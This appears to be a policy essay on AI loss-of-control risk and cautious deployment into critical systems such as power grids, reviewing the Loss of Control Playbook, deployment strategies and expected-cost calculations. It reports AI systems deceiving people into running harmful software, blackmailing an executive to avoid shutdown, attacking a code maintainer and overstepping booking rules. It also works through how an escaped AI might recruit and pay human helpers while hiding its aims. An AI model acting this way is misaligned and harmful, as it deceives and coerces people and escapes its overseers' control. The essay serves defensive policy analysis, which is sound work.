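During the British tests, Mythos 5 also tried to deceive people other than the volunteer. AISI reports that the model researched the software project's maintainers and sent messages and files to real people in an attempt to get them or their AI coding tools to run harmful software. One recipient grew suspicious and opened the code in an isolated environment. None of the serious attempts worked, but the targets were people who review code and have learned to distrust strangers, and a busy clerk might be easier to fool.

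Hackenburg and colleagues found that the share of a persuader's claims about public policy that were false had almost no relation to whether people felt the persuader had made things up. People might be better at spotting false claims about their own work, where a wrong name or procedure stands out. But an AI that had read the company's email would make fewer such mistakes.

An AI with access to email could also find material for threats. In 2025 Anthropic gave models control of a fictional company's email, where they learned that an executive planned to shut them down and was having an affair. In one version, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail the executive in 96 percent of runs. Because the executive was fictional, the experiment didn't test whether a real one would give in. A real person faced milder pressure in February 2026, when an AI agent published an article attacking a volunteer for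 the charting library Matplotlib who had rejected its code. He didn't accept the code and wrote publicly about the episode, which illustrates how threats can fail by giving the target a reason to expose whoever is making them.

### A human comparison: North Korean remote workers

Like an AI seeking a job at an American company, North Korean IT workers can do the work from a computer but lack a US identity, address and bank account. US court cases show how local helpers supplied all three. These cases involve people deceiving companies, so they are a comparison and not evidence about AI.

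In July 2025 a US court sentenced Christina Chapman of Arizona to 102 months in prison. Employers sent laptops to her home, believing their new employee lived there, and she kept the machines running so that workers abroad could log in. She also received the workers' wages. According to the Justice Department, the scheme used 68 stolen identities, placed workers at 309 US companies and earned more than $17 million. It lasted around three years, and investigators found more than 90 laptops in her home.

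Her operation was one of many. In June 2025 the department announced searches of 29 suspected "laptop farms" in 16 states. It said workers in the schemes had obtained jobs at more than 100 US companies, and that one worker had accessed export-controlled military technology at a defence contractor.

Chapman's case involved 309 companies but only one helper. An AI with similar help would have company logins that looked like an employee's and wages paid into a real bank account. If one of those employers were a utility, the AI would have access to its business network without hacking anything.

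The comparison fails in several ways. North Korea could train thousands of workers, move money through contacts in China and keep its people out of reach of American police, whereas an escaped AI would have no state behind it. The workers could also appear in video interviews as the people they were pretending to be, although AI tools are making that easier to fake. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) notes that state-linked groups already use AI to build false identities for such jobs. Chapman thought she was helping people, so her case doesn't show whether she would have knowingly helped an AI. On the other hand, a single AI could hold hundreds of jobs at once if it did each well enough to keep it.

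### Why helpers are a risk to the AI

Every person an AI approaches might report it. Suppose each approach has a 0.1 percent chance of producing an accomplice and a 1 percent chance of producing a report that leads somebody to investigate. If the AI keeps asking until one of these happens, the chance that it finds its accomplice first is

0.1 / (0.1 + 1) ≈ 9%.

Most people who get a strange message delete it, though, and the police ignore many reports. If each approach had a 0.01 percent chance of triggering an investigation, the AI would find an accomplice before an investigation began about 91 percent of the time. A utility can make an investigation more likely by giving staff an easy way to report odd requests and by following up on the reports, including those that seem silly.

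People who agree to help an AI may later reveal the operation. If each helper has an independent 5 percent chance of doing so, the chance that it stays secret is about 60 percent with ten helpers and less than 1 percent with 100. An AI could reduce this risk by dividing the work into tasks that look harmless, so that no helper has a secret to reveal. For example, it could pay one person $10 to photograph a substation, another to collect a parcel, and a third to rent a van. Someone would still have to do the damage, and for that the AI would need either a willing accomplice or a convincing story, such as a forged maintenance order.

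Payments are easier to trace than conversations. Only 13 of the 303 listings that Mehta and Deshkumar collected were priced in cryptocurrency, and the rest used dollars or euros, which normally pass through a company that checks its customers' identities. An AI's first helper is therefore the hardest to pay. That person is also the most valuable, because they can open the account that pays everyone else. But such a person is a single point of failure. When investigators searched Chapman's home, they found the laptops for dozens of jobs.

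These limits constrain some aims more than others. Causing a blackout might require one engineer and a few gig workers who never learn what they were part of. An AI attempting a takeover without machines of its own would need far more people for much longer, and many of them would have to know that they were working for an AI.

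## What this implies for the pace of deployment into critical systems

A utility that refuses to give an AI a login may still have a password stolen in a break-in or given away by an engineer who has been deceived. Refusing can still be worthwhile if it lowers the risk enough, so operators have to judge which access to withhold, for how long, and what to do in the meantime. Researchers and governments disagree about these judgments, partly because they have different deployments in mind.

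### Waiting until researchers understand alignment better

The simplest rule is to keep AI out of high-stakes roles until researchers can tell whether a system is aligned. Narayanan, Kapoor and *AI 2027* all accept a version of this rule for current systems. Stix and colleagues would rule out some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits and safeguards. The main argument for waiting is that a good record can't replace alignment research, because a patient misaligned AI would also have a good record.

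Barak (2026), in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, accepts that a pause in AI development could help safety research catch up, but doubts that it would automatically help society adapt. Governments reacted quickly to COVID-19 but slowly to climate change, and the risks of AI may be more like climate change. Barak also worries that a public backlash could keep AI out of healthcare and driverless cars while armed forces rush ahead with autonomous weapons. Barak works at OpenAI, which earns money from deployment, but the argument doesn't depend on that. The argument is stronger against a general pause than against keeping AI away from circuit breakers, because the narrower restriction wouldn't delay medical treatment.

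A policy of waiting also needs an end point. Researchers haven't agreed on what evidence of alignment would be enough, so a delay could last indefinitely, or end as soon as a competitor stopped waiting.

### Deploying in small steps

Cyber security agencies from five countries recommend adopting AI agents gradually. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five partner agencies, advises organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to critical systems, and to use them only for low-risk tasks. The directorate advises increasing agents' autonomy only as confidence and assurance mature, according to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence*. Barak also defends gradual release, arguing that wide use of each model has taught people about its risks.

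Each step tests the AI only with the access it has at that step. An agent that behaves well when it can spend $100 may behave differently when it can spend $1 million, and the agencies themselves warn that agents may change their behaviour during evaluations. Small steps therefore work best when the remaining limits would hold even if the AI turned out to be misaligned. A bank that raises an agent's spending cap from $100 to $200 still has the cap to rely on as well as the agent's record, but if it removes the cap after a good year, it relies on the record alone.

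### The Loss of Control Playbook

The most detailed scheme for choosing such limits is the *Loss of Control Playbook*, which Stix and colleagues published in November 2025. It concentrates on conditions that an organisation can set for itself. They would ideally have based it on what AI systems can do and tend to do, but researchers don't agree on which abilities could lead to a loss of control, or how strong those abilities would have to be.

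| What the organisation controls | Recommended steps |
|---|---|
| Deployment context: the AI's use and its setting | Decide whether the context is high-stakes, then look for failures that could spread to connected systems |
| Affordances: what the AI can reach | Withhold any that the task doesn't need, work out everything the others make possible, and narrow them through permissions |
| Permissions: what the AI may do with them | Allow the minimum, and weigh the benefit of each permission against the human oversight it removes |

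Stix and colleagues add that a future AI may manipulate users into granting it more affordances and permissions. They class critical infrastructure, the military and AI research as high-stakes settings, but the danger also depends on what the AI does there. An AI that transcribes old documents for an army is much less dangerous than one that helps choose targets.

Their worked example is an assistant that manages someone's email. It doesn't need the internet to answer messages, so the user can remove that access. It doesn't need to delete messages either, because it can archive them. It might attach the wrong private file, so the user could limit it to one folder or approve each email before it is sent. A calendar that shows only busy and free times would let it arrange meetings without seeing what the user's existing appointments are about.

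Each change takes little effort, and none requires knowing whether the assistant is aligned. But Stix and colleagues expect the scheme to weaken over time. Restrictions make an AI less useful, so organisations will want to relax them as AI improves. A much more advanced AI might also persuade people to lift the restrictions, or get around them in ways nobody has foreseen.

### Whether society will reach a "state of vulnerability"

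Stix and colleagues conclude that society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI has, or could acquire by itself, enough ability and access to cause a loss of control, and only a trigger is missing. The trigger could be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction. Apollo Research's summary of the work, *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), describes two routes to this state, which may combine. People might give AI the access because it is profitable, or the AI might exploit weaknesses to get it.

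The evidence since then mostly supports the prediction. AI developers already let agents work on the systems that train and test other models, and in 2026 several models gained access nobody had given them. Society has still restricted AI in some areas. The US requires a human decision to use nuclear weapons, and California took Waymo's cars off its freeways. But a single AI with enough access can create a state of vulnerability, so caution in most places doesn't prevent it.

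How soon loss of control arrives depends on how much harm the definition requires. The Playbook's middle category, *bounded loss of control*, starts at about $1.4 billion in losses and covers great damage that people can contain only with difficulty. Stix and colleagues estimate that a long blackout costs $10,000 to $15,000 per megawatt-hour of unmet demand. In one of their scenarios, 5 to 15 percent of demand in the US and EU goes unmet for three months, which would cost roughly $0.8 trillion to $3.7 trillion.

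A much smaller blackout would also reach the threshold. At $10,000 per megawatt-hour, the threshold is 140,000 megawatt-hours of lost electricity. A region that uses a twentieth of US electricity would lose that much in a little over six hours. The blackout would also have to be hard to contain, but an AI might achieve that if it could keep operators out of their own systems for a day. An AI would need far more to cause a *strict loss of control*, the most severe category, which covers events such as human extinction. Society could therefore be vulnerable to a bounded loss of control for many years without being vulnerable to a strict one.

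Stix and colleagues also argue that, once society is in this state, most paths eventually lead to a loss of control, because nobody can guarantee that an AI will never malfunction. How likely that is depends heavily on the yearly risk, how long it lasts, and whether it falls over time. A 1 percent chance of disaster every year adds up to about 39 percent over 50 years, and a 0.1 percent chance adds up to about 5 percent. If the chance starts at 1 percent and halves every year, the total never exceeds 2 percent, however many years pass.

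The argument therefore works only if the yearly risk stays above some minimum. It might, because new models and wider permissions keep changing the risk. Stix and colleagues call every deployment "a roll of the dice". They advise avoiding or delaying the state of vulnerability where possible, and otherwise continuing to prevent the disaster through testing, monitoring, technical controls and emergency plans. Delay is useful on either view, as long as people use it to lower the yearly risk.

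### Choosing permissions from a model's mistakes

The Playbook leaves an organisation to work out which permissions are dangerous. Pistillo, Faraone and Herman (2026), in *Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security*, suggest starting from the mistakes a model makes in tests. An agency first gives the model questions that resemble its real work. It then lists the access the AI would need to act on wrong answers that are too frequent to be chance. Finally, it removes any access needed to act on those wrong answers but not on the right one.

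One example is an assistant that handles classified records. It receives 11 pages of handwritten notes from a top-secret briefing, and some lines have no classification marking. An analyst cleared only for secret material asks for a summary. The assistant should suggest markings for a person to check, and leave the unmarked lines out of the summary until that check is done. It would be wrong to mark all these lines unclassified and use them. It would also be wrong to mark them all top secret without telling anyone, because that hides material the analyst may be entitled to see.

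The wrong responses rely on permission to add markings to the notes and to use unmarked lines in a summary. The right response needs neither permission, so the assistant can still do its job without them. Similarly, if a model sometimes answered a question about an overloaded line by opening a breaker when it should have alerted an engineer, a grid operator could let it send alerts but not open breakers.

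Pistillo and colleagues illustrate their proposal with a single question and report no results from actual models. They acknowledge that benchmarks can be unrealistic and incomplete, and that models may recognise them as tests. The last problem is serious for misalignment, because a model hiding its aims would give the right answers and keep its permissions. The method is better at finding access that a well-meaning but mistaken AI would misuse.

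It also can't remove access the assistant needs to answer correctly. The assistant must still read top-secret lines to suggest markings for them, and it writes to an analyst who isn't allowed to see them. The agency could reduce this risk by using two AIs. One would read everything but report only to a fully cleared person, and the other would write summaries without receiving the restricted lines.

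### Relying on resilience

Some researchers would put less effort into slowing AI down and more into limiting the damage when it fails. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) thinks damaging AI incidents may become a persistent feature of society, and wants resilience at the centre of national AI strategy. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* describes resilience as politically easier to achieve than a pause. It recommends defences that even a very intelligent AI couldn't argue its way past, such as hand-operated shutdowns for power stations.

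It also recommends preparing for the damage that an emergency response would cause. To stop an AI that had spread widely, a government might have to shut down data centres, networks or even the power supply. Leaders who expected hospitals to fail and food to run out might hesitate for too long. Backup power, food reserves and secure supplies of medicine would make the decision easier, and would also help in a storm.

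Governments were poorly prepared for such decisions in 2025. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), found no shared framework for recognising a loss of control and no clear threshold for declaring an emergency. It recommends agreed detection criteria, mandatory reporting, whistleblower protection, and regular exercises at AI companies. OpenAI's incident a year later illustrates the problem, since the company failed to act on several early signs.

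Some of this work has begun. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), a Chinese standards committee issued an emergency guide for generative AI in September 2025. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes a scale of warning levels. Level 1 covers signs of trouble seen only in research or controlled tests, and level 2 includes isolated incidents in real use. The break-ins of 2026 don't fit either level neatly, because they started in tests and reached real companies. An agency using the scale would need to decide in advance how to classify such cases.

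Resilience takes time to build, which is the strongest reason not to rely on it alone. A utility can't replace its controllers or train new engineers in a month, so it may need to delay some deployments while it prepares. Resilience also depends on someone noticing the problem. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI gains significant control over resources before anyone detects it.

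### Whether caution helps the first AI that escapes

Karnofsky's "dry tinder" argument favors faster deployment, since holding AI back may leave idle chips and well-paid work for the first AI to escape. But a grid operator that keeps AI away from its circuit breakers creates neither. Companies could use AI widely for programming and customer service, which would take up most of those chips and that work, while utilities kept it out of their control networks.

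The argument is therefore a reason not to slow all deployment equally. It would apply to critical systems only if the rules for them made AI scarce elsewhere, for example by requiring the same approval for a coding assistant as for a breaker controller. Wide deployment also has to involve AIs that compete with an escaped AI, or it won't remove that AI's opportunity. If most of the AIs already at work were copies of the same misaligned model, they might help it.

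### Why delay needs security

Withholding a login achieves little if an AI can easily steal one, and securing a network achieves little if the operator gives the AI a login anyway. With the earlier calculation, in which *a* is the chance that an AI gets in without permission, an AI that wants access to the dispatch system succeeds this often:

| | Weak security (*a* = 0.8) | Strong security (*a* = 0.1) |
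|---|---|---|
| Operator grants the login | 100% | 100% |
| Operator withholds the login | 80% | 10% |

An operator that announces a two-year delay should therefore say what it will repair in that time. Otherwise the delay might only give hackers, human or AI, time to improve.

Some deployment could also make withholding more effective. Barak expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, partly because hospitals and city governments that can't afford security staff could use agents to install updates and watch for intruders. A ban on all agents in critical organisations would also block this use. But a security agent needs access to many systems, so a misaligned one would be especially dangerous. In July the Australian Signals Directorate suggested logging what such agents do and keeping a way to halt them. An operator could also start by having the agent only find and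 report problems, while staff make the repairs.

### Withdrawing an AI that people depend on

A mistaken deployment may be much harder to correct than a mistaken delay. Operators who delay can still deploy later, though they can't recover the benefits they missed, whereas both the AI's actions and the deployment itself can be difficult to undo.

GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes a small example of the first problem. An AI assistant changed an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes for its user earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't put them back. The gym could stop using such assistants immediately, but that wouldn't restore the customer's place.

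The second problem develops slowly. CISA and its partners advise operators to keep a way of returning to manual control or older automation, but either fallback requires people who know how to use it. If a tenth of those people leave each year and nobody trains replacements, fewer than half remain after seven years. The operator would still have the authority to switch the AI off, but might consider that too risky. By then, other companies may have built their own systems around the AI's output, and the operator can't retrain those companies' staff.

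An operator can check how much it depends on the AI by running without it for one shift a month. If the shift goes badly, the operator learns that it depends on the AI more than it thought, while the AI is still available. These exercises cost money, and a manager who has never had a problem will be tempted to cancel them, so a regulator could make them a condition of giving the AI more authority.

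### Three deployments compared

The case for delay differs greatly between deployments, even within a single utility. For example, a utility might be considering an AI that forecasts demand from data the control network sends out, an agent that pays suppliers up to $1,000 a day, and an agent that can open breakers.

| | Read-only forecaster | Payment agent with a cap | Breaker agent |
|---|---|---|---|
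| Access it adds beyond what an AI could take | Little control, but some influence over decisions | A funded account in a real company's name | A great deal if the control network is secure |
| Can people undo it? | Yes, if they keep another forecasting method | Some payments, and the deployment quite easily | They can close breakers again, but not undo the harm |
| Could many copies fail together? | Yes, if neighbouring grids use the same model | Yes, because each copy has its own cap | Yes, and failures could spread between grids |
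| What delay costs | Less accurate forecasts and more spare capacity | Staff time and slower payments | Some faster responses, though relays already handle the most urgent faults |

The forecaster is the easiest to approve. Its main danger is an error that affects several grids at once. If a grid needs 40,000 megawatts and the forecast is 3 percent too low, it will be 1,200 megawatts short. Its operator could normally buy that from neighbouring grids, but not if they relied on the same model and were short too. Running an older forecasting method alongside the AI would reveal many such errors cheaply. CISA and its partners warn that operating data is valuable to attackers, so the utility should send out no more of it than the forecast needs.

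Deploying an AI as a payment agent gives it access to a bank account, which it would struggle to get by itself. Models in the business tests had accounts only because people supplied them, so withholding an account may be more effective than withholding a password. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical company that gives an agent too much access, letting it approve purchases and checking its permissions only once. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments. The records look normal because a trusted agent made them.

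A cap limits how much of this damage one agent can do, but not the total across many agents. If 10,000 companies each ran a copy with a $1,000 daily cap, and all the copies misbehaved for three days before anyone stopped them, they could spend $30 million. That is about a fiftieth of the Playbook's threshold for a bounded loss of control, but it would rent about 1,700 data-centre chips for a year at $2 an hour each, which would be very useful to an escaped AI. A list of approved suppliers would prevent most of this, because the agents couldn't pay a cloud company that wasn't on it. With both limits in place, a long delay seems hard to justify.

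The breaker agent is different because one day of misuse could be so expensive. At the Playbook's lower price, a one-day blackout in a region that uses a twentieth of US electricity would cost about $5.3 billion. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that an AI tries to cause such a blackout, and that it succeeds whenever it has access. Granting access then has an expected cost of $5.3 million a year. Withholding access saves about $4.8 million of that if the network is well secured, but only about $1.1 million if it is badly secured.

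If the agent would bring $2 million a year in benefits, the utility with the secure network should withhold access. By the same calculation, the badly secured utility should grant it, since an AI could probably get in anyway, but that utility would do better to secure its network first. The 1 in 1,000 chance is an assumption, and if it were ten times higher, every expected loss would be ten times larger. The calculation also leaves out deaths and the possibility that copies at several utilities act on the same day.

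A utility that wanted the breaker agent's benefits could start by letting it recommend actions while engineers carried them out. Later, the utility might let the agent open a few breakers that can't cut off customers, with a separate device limiting it to one operation every ten minutes. The agent would have to be unable to reprogram that device. An agent restricted this way could still cause trouble, but engineers would have time to notice and disconnect it before it could black out a region.
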